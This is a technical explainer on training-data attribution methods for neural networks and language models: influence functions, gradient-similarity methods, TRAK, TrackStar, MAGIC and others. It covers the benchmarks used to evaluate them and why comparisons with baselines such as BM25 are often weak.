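# Baselines and benchmarks in training-data attribution: why state-of-the-art claims are often weakly supported, and what common evaluation would change

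## What does a training-data attribution method compute?

A training-data attribution method tries to estimate how much each item in a model's training data contributed to something the model does, and it gives each item a number. Suppose a language model completes "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw". Obvious candidates for the training documents that contributed are a biography of Curie and a page on Polish science that mentions the city and the physicist in different paragraphs. Less obvious candidates are the thousands of sentences about other people that contain "was born in" followed by a city, from which the model learned that a place name belongs there.

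### The removal counterfactual

A *training example* is one item of training data, such as a document, a passage, or a labelled image. The *query* is the model output that needs explaining, here the completion "Warsaw". Researchers quantify the query with a measurement, usually the loss, which is the error that training reduces. For text, the loss is low when the model gives the output a high probability. An *attribution score* is a single number for one pair of training example and query.

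For most methods the score is meant to answer a what-if question. Remove that one document, retrain the model, and see how the loss on "Warsaw" changes. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, write this leave-one-out effect as

$$\tau_{\text{LOO}}(z_q, z_m) = f(z_q, \theta^{*}(\mathcal{D} \setminus \{z_m\})) - f(z_q, \theta^{*}(\mathcal{D}))$$

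where $z_q$ is the query, $z_m$ the training example, $f$ the measurement and $\theta^{*}(\mathcal{D})$ the model's parameters after training on dataset $\mathcal{D}$. With the loss as the measurement, a positive number means that the query's loss rises once the document is gone, so the document was helping.

Nobody computes this directly for a large language model. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million passages and documents. Exact leave-one-out scores for that model would take 365 million further training runs.

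### The influence function

The standard shortcut comes from robust statistics, which studies how far a single data point can move an estimate. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it into deep learning. The reasoning goes as follows. Each training example has a gradient, a list of how much its loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and one can picture that gradient as a pull on the parameters. When training has reached the lowest possible loss, the pulls of all the examples cancel out. Reduce the weight of one document a little and the balance breaks, so the best parameters shift to a new resting point. Koh and Liang calculate how fast that resting point moves as the weight changes, then extend the movement in a straight line to the point where the document's weight is zero. The query's own gradient converts the movement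 into a change in the measurement:

$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta f(\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

$n$ is the number of training examples, $\hat\theta$ are the trained parameters, and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ are the parameters after removing example $z$. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

The training gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$ is the contribution to the training-loss gradient that is lost when $z$ is removed. It tends to be large for examples that the model fits badly, which is why outliers can dominate a ranking.

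$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse shrinks the parameter change along sharply curved directions, where moving would greatly increase the loss on the remaining examples, and allows a larger change along flat ones. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points.

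The query gradient $\nabla_\theta f(\hat\theta)$ isolates the part of the parameter shift that affects this query. If removing a document shifts the parameters far in a direction unrelated to "Warsaw", the score is still close to zero.

The approximation can be very close, even when the removed point is far from the rest. Suppose the model is a single number fitted by least squares to 100 data points with a mean of 50, and we remove a point with the value 149. The formula predicts that the fitted number falls by 0.99, and it actually falls by exactly 1. Koh and Liang found a similarly close match on a real task when they removed the 500 most influential images one at a time and retrained a linear classifier of handwritten digits. They also showed that the middle factor, $H^{-1}$, matters. In a classifier that separates 1s from 7s, dropping it made every training image of a 7 look helpful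 for recognising a test 7, when many were harmful.

### Why the Hessian needs approximating and damping

Neural networks cause two problems. The first is the size of the Hessian, which has one row and one column per parameter. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it would have about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Koh and Liang avoided constructing the matrix by using an iterative procedure that needs only the product of the Hessian and a vector. But each iteration takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and accurate answers often require thousands of iterations.

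The derivation also assumes that there is a single best set of parameters and that training found it. Large networks usually have many equally good solutions, and developers stop training early. The loss may then be flat in some directions, which makes the inverse of the Hessian undefined, or curve downwards in others. The usual remedy is to replace $H$ with a related matrix that never has negative curvature, such as the Gauss-Newton Hessian, and to apply damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to every entry on the diagonal. A direction with curvature 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000 in the undamped inverse, but only about 10 with $\lambda = 0.1$. $\lambda$ therefore determines how much the flat directions count, and a poor choice can make a good method perform badly.

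These repairs also change what the formula estimates. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, accept that influence functions match retraining poorly in modern networks. They interpret the damped version as approximating a more local effect, which is how the parameters would shift if one added the example and kept training, with a penalty for moving away from the current parameters and outputs. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, say it is unclear whether the scalable variants still approximate leave-one-out at all. Two methods can therefore both be said to measure influence and yet estimate different quantities.

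### The gradient methods

The main gradient methods differ in what they do about $H^{-1}$ and in how much of the training run they use.

**Gradient similarity.** The crudest option is to drop the Hessian. GradDot takes the dot product of the query gradient and the training gradient. GradSim, also known as GradCos, first scales both gradients to unit length, so only their direction counts. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that without this scaling, a few outlier examples with very large gradients can get inflated scores. Both methods need only the final model and the training data.

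**TracIn.** Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from a different question: by how much did the query's loss fall at the steps where the model trained on this example? The practical version adds up gradient dot products over saved checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model during training, and weights each by the learning rate $\eta_c$ in force at that point:

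$$\text{score}(z_m, z_q) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \eta_c\; g_c(z_m) \cdot g_c(z_q)$$

where $C$ is the number of checkpoints and $g_c(z)$ the gradient of the loss on example $z$ at checkpoint $c$. The method needs checkpoints but no matrix inversion. Its target is not removal. If the training set holds two copies of the Curie biography, deleting one may change nothing, so leave-one-out gives each copy a score near zero, while TracIn credits both. Garima and colleagues count this in their method's favour, and for someone who wants to know where a fact came from it probably is.

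*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) replaces the network with a linear approximation around its final parameters. That turns the problem into logistic regression with gradients as inputs, for which statisticians have long had a good leave-one-out formula. Random projection, meaning multiplication by a random matrix, reduces each gradient to a few thousand or tens of thousands of numbers, and a small matrix built from these stands in for the Hessian. TRAK then averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data and sets small scores to zero. The full method therefore requires training the model several times, although checkpoints from one run can be substituted with less computation.

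**EK-FAC** (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) needs only the final model. It ignores interactions between layers, so the curvature matrix splits into one block per layer. It then treats each block as a product of two much smaller matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs, and re-estimates the curvature along each resulting axis. Grosse and colleagues used it on models of up to 52 billion parameters, but only on the multilayer-perceptron layers and a fraction of the pretraining data.

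**TrackStar.** Chang and colleagues turn each example into a compact vector and score a pair by the cosine between the two vectors:

$$G_\theta(z) = R^{-1/2}\, P_d\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \text{Loss}(z, \theta)}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{G_\theta(z_m)}{\lVert G_\theta(z_m)\rVert} \cdot \frac{G_\theta(z_q)}{\lVert G_\theta(z_q)\rVert}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{V}$, the typical size of each parameter's gradient, keeps a few parameters with large gradients from dominating the rest. The random projection $P_d$ reduces the gradient to 65,536 numbers, and $R^{-1/2}$ takes the place of the inverse Hessian. $R$ is computed partly from the queries, so wording they all share, such as "was born in", counts for less. TrackStar needs the final model and the optimiser's record of gradient sizes. None of these corrections is guaranteed to help. In a toy digit experiment in the blog post *Explaining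 TrackStar from Right to Left*, dividing by $\sqrt{V}$ raised the share of correct comparisons from 72.8% to 95.4% on data with irrelevant large-scale features, but lowered it from 100% to 95.4% on clean data. Its author offers the experiment as intuition rather than evidence, but it does show that a correction's value can depend on the data.

**SOURCE**, introduced by Bae and colleagues, divides the training run into a few segments and assumes that gradients and curvature stay constant within each. This gives a formula much like the influence function for each segment, and the method follows an example's effect through to the end of training. In their experiments, it used six checkpoints and took about six times as much computation as EK-FAC influence functions. It also needs the learning rates, but it can handle models that were trained in several stages or stopped early. The derivation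 sets the damping to 1/(learning rate × number of steps), so nobody has to tune it by hand.

**MAGIC** (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to each training example's weight, without approximating the curvature. It fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that training always ends in the same place, then works backwards through every update. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes this derivative, the metagradient, as "a gradient taken through the entire training procedure". Predicting the effect of removing examples is still approximate, because it extrapolates linearly from a tiny change in weight to full removal, and accuracy falls as more data is removed. MAGIC needs full control of training. The training routine must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the example weights change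 the derivative only slightly, and many standard routines must be modified to meet that condition. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) points out that when users download an already trained model, MAGIC and SOURCE can cover only the fine-tuning they do themselves.

### The simple baselines

A baseline is whatever a new method has to beat. The simple ones use no gradients and cost little.

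**Random choice** is the minimum baseline, and attribution methods don't always beat it. Ilyas and Engstrom found that existing methods did no better than random guessing at predicting how removing fine-tuning data would affect a two-billion-parameter language model.

**BM25** is a search-engine formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query:

$$\text{BM25}(D, Q) = \sum_{w \in Q} \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{N - n_w + 0.5}{n_w + 0.5}\right) \cdot \frac{f_{w,D}\,(k_1 + 1)}{f_{w,D} + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

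$N$ is the number of documents, $n_w$ the number that contain word $w$, and $f_{w,D}$ the count of $w$ in document $D$. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. The fraction makes each repetition of a word add less to the score than the one before, and it lowers the scores of documents longer than the average, avgdl. The constants are usually near $k_1 = 1.2$ and $b = 0.75$.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents that average ten words each, and the query is "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". Document A reads "Marie Curie, the physicist, left Warsaw for Paris in 1891". Document B reads "The painter was born in Kraków and died in Vienna". Both have ten words, so length doesn't affect the comparison.

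| Query word | Documents containing it | Weight | Score in A | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 4 | 5.40 | 5.40 | 0 |
| Warsaw | 10 | 4.56 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Marie | 20 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0 |
| born | 150 | 1.89 | 0 | 1.89 |
| was | 600 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| in | 900 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| **Total** | | | **13.96** | **2.55** |

BM25 scores A much higher than B, although A never states where Curie was born. B might still have contributed to the answer by strengthening the model's tendency to follow "was born in" with a city, but BM25 can capture almost none of that effect.

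**RepSim** runs the query and each training example through the trained model and compares their internal activations, for instance at the last hidden layer. It needs only forward passes, so it takes much less compute than methods that use gradients.

**External text embeddings** work the same way, but the vectors come from a separate model built for search. Chang and colleagues used one called Gecko.

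**Direct judgement** uses a classifier or language model to check whether each document supports the fact or shows the behaviour. One example is the harmful-text classifier WildGuard, which Quirke and colleagues mention as an alternative way to filter training data.

Of these, only RepSim uses the trained model's internals. Random choice, BM25, external embeddings and an outside judge use at most the text of the query and the documents. If two different models both answered "Warsaw", all of these except random choice would return the same ranking for both. Bae and colleagues object that similarity methods, including RepSim, have no link to the removal counterfactual and cannot identify harmful examples. That is a fair objection to using them as explanations. But if a method that uses none of the model's internals matches one that differentiates through billions of parameters, then either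 the test does not depend on what is particular to that model or the gradients do not capture it.

### What "state of the art" asserts

A state-of-the-art claim means that a method is better than specific other methods, on a specific test, with a specific amount of computational resources. The claim may not hold if any of the three changes.

The baselines vary a good deal between papers. Park and colleagues compared TRAK with influence functions, TracIn, representation similarity and several methods based on retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC with TRAK and EK-FAC. Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with TRAK, BM25 and Gecko.

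The tests vary too. Park and colleagues, and Ilyas and Engstrom, both used the linear datamodeling score, which compares predicted outputs with those of models retrained on random subsets of the data. But Park and colleagues left out half the data and averaged over five models per subset, while Ilyas and Engstrom held all randomness fixed and got their best results with 1% of the data removed. Quirke and colleagues used Ilyas and Engstrom's kind of test to compare four methods on the small language model GPT-2. MAGIC scored 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18, where 1 is a perfect ranking. MAGIC's lead is large, but the order of EK-FAC and TrackStar is harder to interpret because TrackStar ran on compressed gradients and EK-FAC on full ones.

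Park and colleagues claim only that TRAK has the best tradeoff between speed and accuracy, not the best accuracy. For each query, MAGIC needs three to five times as much compute as training the model. It was still the fastest of the three methods in its paper for a single query on a small image classifier, where TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But a thousand queries would take MAGIC the equivalent of 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, while the compute needed for TRAK and EK-FAC would stay roughly the same.

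## How are attribution scores tested?

Most attribution scores predict the effect of removing training data, so the obvious test is to remove some and retrain. Leave-one-out correlation, the linear datamodeling score and removal tests all do this. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so many papers instead test whether a method finds documents already known to be relevant, or whether its scores help with a practical task such as cleaning a dataset.

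### Leave-one-out correlation

Researchers test attribution scores by measuring the leave-one-out effects of many training examples and correlating those effects with the scores. Measuring each effect requires retraining the model, so in practice they test only a sample of the training examples.

Even testing a sample can take a lot of computation, because removing one example rarely changes the model much. Training a network twice on the same data with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data, produces two different models, and the difference between them often hides the effect of removing one example. Deng and colleagues note that a model trained without one example is often indistinguishable from the original, even when researchers average over several seeds. *RL-IF* (2026), which attributes the behaviour of reinforcement-learning agents to their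 training data, describes the signal-to-noise ratio of individual examples as "extremely low" and adds a test based on larger groups.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026) show in *LoRIF* how much work a careful leave-one-out test takes. LoRIF compresses stored gradients so that influence-function methods can run on larger models. To validate it, they used a small GPT-2 task with only 1,024 training examples. They removed 50 of the examples one at a time, repeated each removal with 50 seeds, and paired each run with a full-data run on the same seed. Measuring the effects of 50 examples therefore took 2,550 training runs. The average rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA, the earlier method it builds on.

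### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues proposed a test with a larger signal, which changes much more of the training set at once. The tester draws random subsets of the training data, trains models on each subset, and measures their output on the query. The attribution method predicts each output by adding up the scores of the examples in that subset:

$$g_\tau(z_q, S) = \sum_{z_m \in S} \tau(z_q, z_m)$$

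The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the measured outputs and these predictions:

$$\text{LDS}(\tau, z_q) = \rho\Big(\big\{\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\, f(z_q, \theta(S_j; \xi))\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\; \big\{g_\tau(z_q, S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big)$$

The random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ each contain the same fraction $\alpha$ of the training data. Training on subset $S_j$ with seed $\xi$ gives the parameters $\theta(S_j; \xi)$, and $\mathbb{E}_\xi$ is the average over seeds. The Spearman correlation $\rho$ compares only the order of two lists. It is 1 when the orders match, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

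Suppose a training set has four examples, A, B, C and D, with scores 4, 1, 0 and −2. Here a positive score means that including the example should raise the output, such as the model's confidence in the right answer. There are six subsets of two examples.

| Subset | Predicted | Measured output | Predicted rank | Measured rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
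| AC | 4 | 0.7 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| AD | 2 | 0.8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| BC | 1 | 0.4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| BD | −1 | 0.3 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| CD | −2 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{6 \times (6^2 - 1)} = 0.77$$

Half of the total error comes from CD, which the method ranked last but which came fourth. The size of the predictions doesn't affect the LDS. Multiplying all four scores by 1,000 would leave it at 0.77, so a high LDS doesn't mean that a method can predict how far an output will move.

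A real benchmark repeats the calculation for up to 2,000 queries and averages the results. Extra queries add little compute, because the same retrained models can be used for every query and every method being compared. Most of the compute goes into retraining, which takes one run per seed for each subset. More seeds reduce the training noise in the measured outputs. Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 subsets, for a total of 500 runs. Bae and colleagues also used 100 subsets but trained between 5 and 100 models on each, so some of their settings took up to 10,000 runs. At the low end, *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used 50 retrained models per experiment.

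All of these runs produce a single result, for one model design, one dataset and one subset size. If any of the three changes, the runs have to be repeated. With half the data in each subset, 500 runs take roughly as much compute as training on the full dataset 250 times. That is manageable for GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, but hardly anyone has enough compute to do it for a large language model. Li and colleagues used LDS on GPT-2 small and called it infeasible for their 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter models. Briefly fine-tuning an existing model on each subset takes less compute, but then the test covers only the fine-tuning data, not what the model learned in pretraining.

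For their larger models, Li and colleagues switched to the *tail-patch score*, which Chang and colleagues had introduced with TrackStar. The tester trains the finished model for one more step on a method's highest-ranked examples and measures how much the probability of the query's answer rises. On the 7-billion-parameter model, LoRIF's best configuration scored 0.99% and LoGRA's 0.55%. This test needs one training step, whereas LDS needs a whole run. But it measures how much the finished model can still learn from an example, which may be little if the model already learned that example thoroughly in training.

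LDS also assumes that the effect of a group of examples is the sum of their individual effects. This assumption fails easily. Suppose a model needs two facts to answer a query, A and B both state the first fact, and C and D both state the second. Of the six pairs, AC, AD, BC and BD produce a right answer, while AB and CD don't. The four examples are equally useful, so a sensible method gives them equal scores. Every pair then gets the same predicted total, even though four pairs succeed and two fail. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the same point with a case in which four subsets have a utility of one and two have zero, and a method that predicts each subset's result directly gets a perfect correlation. LDS thus tests how useful the scores are when added together, so a method gets no credit for modeling combinations of examples.

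Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, point out that LDS also can't evaluate attribution for one specific trained model. The measured outputs come from newly trained models, usually averaged over seeds, and not from the model being explained. If that model behaves unusually because of the order in which it saw its training data, a method that finds this cause won't get a higher LDS for doing so. Zhang and colleagues also found that attribution scores computed on untrained networks were still informative, which suggests that a method can do fairly well on standard tests without using anything a particular model has learned.

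LDS values from different papers are also hard to compare. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), every method scored higher when the pool of training images was smaller, so an LDS of 0.4 in one paper may be no better than 0.3 in another.

### Removal and brittleness tests

LDS uses random subsets, which mostly contain examples with little bearing on the query. In a removal test, the tester instead deletes the $k$ examples that a method considers most important, retrains the model, and measures how much the query's output changes, with a larger change indicating a better method.

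Park and colleagues ran such a test on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they deleted the 400 training examples that each method scored highest, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained. Deleting the examples with the highest TRAK scores reduced the similarity between the model's representations of the image and its caption by 0.36. Deleting the nearest neighbours in CLIP's own representation space, a simple baseline much like RepSim, reduced it by 0.11, and deleting the examples with the highest TracIn scores had no significant effect. I think this is good evidence for TRAK, because the test includes a baseline that takes little compute and measures what attribution is supposed to predict.

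Unlike in LDS, methods and queries can't share retrained models, because each method deletes different examples for each query. Park and colleagues averaged over ten training runs, which implies 3,000 runs for three methods, 100 pairs and one value of $k$.

The *brittleness test* turns the question around and asks how many examples one has to remove before a correct prediction becomes wrong. The smallest such number is the size of the query's data support:

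$$\text{support}(z_q) = \min\{\,|S| : \text{a model trained on } \mathcal{D} \setminus S \text{ misclassifies } z_q\,\}$$

Nobody can find this minimum by trying every set. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, which form about 3 × 10⁴⁰ possible sets of ten. Testers instead use the attribution scores to guide the search. If deleting the 20 images a method scores highest flips the prediction, the true support is at most 20. The method that finds the smallest set that flips the prediction ranks first.

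Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, describe a typical protocol. They train a model on the full data and pick 100 test images that it classifies correctly, or 50 queries for a text task. For each query, they delete the examples that a method selects, retrain from scratch, and check whether the prediction is now wrong. They repeat this with increasingly large deletions and report the share of queries flipped at each size. They stop testing a query once it flips, which saves compute, but a chance flip would then presumably count at every larger size. The curve for random deletion is therefore an important comparison. Bae and colleagues guard against chance flips by checking whether the query is misclassified on average over several seeds.

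The number of training examples needed to flip a prediction also depends on whether the tester removes the examples or mislabels them. *Datamodels* (2022) distinguishes removal from mislabelling, which keeps the examples in the dataset but gives them wrong labels. Mislabelling is a much stronger intervention. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, 35 well-chosen wrong labels were enough to flip the prediction. Counts from mislabelling therefore can't be compared with counts from removal.

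Redundancy is the main weakness of all removal tests, as it is of leave-one-out. A method could correctly identify 50 of the 200 pages that state a fact, but deleting those 50 might change nothing because the other 150 remain. Tailor and colleagues make the related criticism that picking the top-scoring examples one by one can fill the list with near-duplicates. Removal tests also evaluate only the top of the ranking.

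### The same-class shortcut

In classification, a method can beat random deletion on a removal test using only the query's label. For example, if the query is a photograph of a dog, the method could give every training image of a dog a score of 1 and every other image 0. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so deleting 1,000 of the method's top-ranked images removes a fifth of the dogs, whereas deleting 1,000 random images removes only about 100 dogs. The retrained model will recognise dogs less well in the first case, so its prediction for the query is more likely to change.

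Some tests directly reward this behaviour. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) introduced the *identical class test*, which requires the highest-ranked training example to have the same class as the model's prediction for the query. The rationale is that users will distrust an explanation such as "this is a cat because it resembles a dog". This is a reasonable minimum requirement, and some methods failed it. But the label-only method above would always pass, so passing is not evidence that a method has found the causes of a prediction. Likewise, it is not in itself a good sign that most of the top examples come from the right class, as Park and colleagues observed for TRAK.

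The usual fix is to let every method choose only from training examples with the query's label. If the query is a dog, all methods then delete the same number of dogs, so any difference in their results must come from which dogs they chose. Random choice also becomes a much stronger baseline, because it too deletes only dogs. Tailor and colleagues used this restriction in their brittleness test, which was modelled on experiments by Bae and colleagues that did not use it.

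Restricting the candidates prevents the test from showing whether a method can find influential examples in other classes, such as a dog mislabelled as a cat. It can also favour some methods over others. The scores that Tailor and colleagues propose, for example, ignore the labels and don't distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones. The restriction supplies the label information that these scores lack, and Tailor and colleagues acknowledge that it may have amplified their good results.

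### Retrieving known documents

A retrieval test requires no retraining. The tester starts with queries for which someone has marked the correct training documents, such as those that state the relevant fact. The attribution method ranks all the training documents, and the tester checks how high the marked ones appear.

*Recall@k* is the share of the correct documents that appear among the $k$ highest-ranked. If a fact has ten supporting documents and three of them are in the top 50, Recall@50 is 0.3. Deng and colleagues instead define it as the share of queries for which the true fact appears in the top $k$, so the same query would count as a full success.

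*Mean reciprocal rank* (MRR) depends only on the rank of the first correct document for each query. The tester divides 1 by that rank and averages the results over queries. If the first correct document comes 1st, 4th and 20th for three queries, the MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.43.

A method can score much better on one of the two measures than on the other. Tailor and colleagues tested this with a backdoor in CIFAR-10. They added a small black-and-white pattern to the corner of 50 training images per class and gave those images a wrong label, so that the model learned to misclassify any image with the pattern. The 50 doctored images are the correct answers for each query. EK-FAC reached an MRR of 0.50 but a Recall@50 of only 0.06, because it often ranked one doctored image near the top and missed nearly all the others. RepSim, a simple baseline, had a Recall@50 of 0.985, compared with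 0.009 for TRAK and 0.011 for random choice. The paper's best new method scored 1.000, but there was almost no room to improve on RepSim.

Retrieval tests work for models of any size because the tester only needs to compute scores. Quirke and colleagues include a synthetic set of facts with their software for evaluating methods on models that are too large to retrain many times.

The weak point of testing against marked documents is the assumption that those documents caused the model's answer. This is safe for a planted backdoor, because the researchers put the cause there themselves, but much less safe for ordinary facts. Park and colleagues checked it on FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark that marks which short texts express which facts. They took 50 queries that a fine-tuned language model answered correctly, deleted the marked texts, and fine-tuned again. Accuracy on those queries fell by only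 12%, even though the training set supposedly no longer stated the facts directly. When they instead deleted the texts that TRAK ranked highest, accuracy fell by 34%.

They suggest several explanations. The marking may contain errors. The model may combine facts, working out which country has the largest pyramid from one text that places the pyramid in Giza and another that places Giza in Egypt. It may also learn from the form of a sentence, so that a text about Bulgarians helps it learn to call someone from Korea a Korean. In each case, the documents that state the fact are not the only ones that produce the answer, so a method that finds the real causes will score lower.

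When nobody has labeled any documents, a language model can judge relevance. Li and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate from 1 to 5 how relevant the top-ranked example was to each of 1,000 queries. On the 7-billion-parameter model, LoRIF averaged 3.04 and LoGRA 2.49, with ties on 57% of queries. A high rating shows that a person inspecting the results would find them sensible, but the judge can't tell whether a relevant text influenced the model.

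### Tests by application

The last kind of test measures whether the scores are useful for a practical task. Bae and colleagues warn that the connection between such tasks and predicting the effect of removing training examples is often unclear, so a method could improve at one without improving at the other.

In *mislabel detection*, some training examples have wrong labels and the method has to find them. The usual indicator is self-influence, the score that an example gets when it is also the query. A wrongly labelled image tends to have high self-influence because the rest of the data doesn't support its label. The test is easy to run because it needs only one trained model and a list of the bad labels. But it checks only a small part of an attribution method's output. A training set of 50,000 images has 2.5 billion pairs of training example and query, and self-influence uses 50,000 of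 them. Partly for this reason, Deng and colleagues question the task's relevance to evaluating attribution.

In *data selection*, the tester keeps the examples with the best scores, trains on them, and measures accuracy on new data. *Filtering* removes the examples with the worst scores, for example to make a model less toxic. Each choice of data needs at least one training run, so comparing a few choices takes much less compute than LDS. Both tests also need a good set of validation queries to define what counts as useful.

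When attribution scores are tested by using them to select training data, the result also depends on the rule for combining scores across queries and choosing examples. This rule can matter as much as the scores do. Tailor and colleagues had each method choose 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set. For the existing methods, they averaged the scores over 500 queries and took the highest-scoring images. Models trained on the selected images reached 23.2% accuracy with EK-FAC and 15.7% with TRAK, compared with 30.8% for a random selection and 35.3% for the team's own method, InfoGain.

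EK-FAC and TRAK did poorly partly because selecting the images with the highest average scores produced badly unbalanced sets, with too many images from some classes and too few from others. When Tailor and colleagues gave each class a fixed quota, all the existing methods improved substantially but still performed worse than InfoGain. Part of InfoGain's remaining lead may come from its selection rule, which picks images one at a time and takes account of those already chosen, rather than from better estimates of influence.

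Testers can rarely afford to pretrain a large language model on each selection of data, so most continue training an existing model or fine-tune it on the selected data. Deng and colleagues caution that gains from such light training may not carry over to a full pretraining run.

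## When does word matching beat gradient methods at tracing facts?

Fact tracing means finding the training documents that state or support a fact the model produces. Word matching with BM25 should do well at this when a document states the fact, since a document saying that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw will nearly always contain "Curie" and "Warsaw", but it should do badly at finding documents that taught the model the answer less directly. Published comparisons disagree on whether BM25 or gradient methods do better. Most of the disagreement arises because tests differ in whether they score methods on finding documents that state the fact or documents that led the model to produce it, and in how much word overlap they allow between queries and the correct documents.

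### Real facts

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first quantitative benchmark for fact tracing. It uses facts that the language model mT5 got wrong after pretraining but predicted correctly after fine-tuning on 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank examples made from Wikipedia abstracts. The model presumably learned those facts during fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning sentences that express them count as the correct documents.

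BM25 reached a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.78. TracIn reached 0.49 with fine-tuning checkpoints and 0.62 with pretraining checkpoints. Similarity between the model's internal representations reached 0.64 at best, and adding its scores to TracIn's gave 0.68. BM25 and this combination were much closer on recall@10, at 0.61 and 0.62.

The experiment's design makes BM25's win on MRR more convincing. Akyürek and colleagues tuned the neural methods extensively, trying different layers, checkpoints and ways of scaling gradients, but left BM25 untuned. They also made the search easier for TracIn. Computing gradients for every training example would have taken too long, so TracIn only had to reorder a short list made up of all the correct documents, BM25's top 100 results and 200 other examples. Searching the whole dataset would not change BM25's score, but TracIn's MRR could only stay the same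 or fall.

Both neural methods worked best with the embedding layer, which turns each word into a vector before the model has processed any context. The most successful way of comparing representations was therefore close to word matching.

Chang and colleagues did away with the short list. For 5,415 facts, they ranked 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, and then all 365 million passages in their model's training data. The size of the search made a large difference. Their version of TRAK had an MRR of 0.401 with 300 wrong candidates per query and 0.001 with all the Wikipedia sentences. TrackStar coped much better but still trailed both of the search methods that ignore the model:

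| Method | MRR, Wikipedia sentences | Tail-patch, Wikipedia sentences | MRR, training set | Tail-patch, training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Gecko embeddings | 0.620 | 0.31% | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% | 0.338 | 2.11% |

Nobody had marked which of the 365 million passages state which facts, so Chang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each retrieved passage stated the fact. When they checked 200 of these judgments by hand, 13% of the passages the model accepted did not state the fact, and 11% of those it rejected did. Errors of that size are unlikely to explain why BM25's MRR was twice TrackStar's.

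### Statements and causes

The order reverses in the tail-patch columns, which give the average rise in the right answer's probability after one further training step on a top-ten passage. On the training set, TrackStar's passages raised the probability about two and a half times as much as BM25's. On the Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised it more than the annotated sentences that state the fact, which raised it by 0.52%. The main defence of gradient methods rests on these results and argues that the passages that state a fact, which BM25 finds, are often not the ones that affect the model's answer most.

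There is an obvious worry about this test. If one training step on document $z_m$ changes the parameters by $-\eta \nabla L(z_m)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, then the query's loss changes by about

$$L(z_q, \theta - \eta \nabla L(z_m)) - L(z_q, \theta) \approx -\eta\, \nabla L(z_q) \cdot \nabla L(z_m)$$

The product on the right is GradDot. Tail-patch therefore measures something very close to what gradient methods calculate, which gives them an advantage. But this advantage can't fully explain their results. On the training set, a gradient dot product scored only 0.04%, far below BM25. Scaling the same gradients to unit length raised the score to 1.95%. Chang and colleagues were somewhat surprised that such corrections helped, and suggest that the corrections remove noise.

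More seriously, tail-patch undervalues documents the model has already learned thoroughly, even if they taught it the fact. It therefore gives weaker evidence about causes than a retraining test would.

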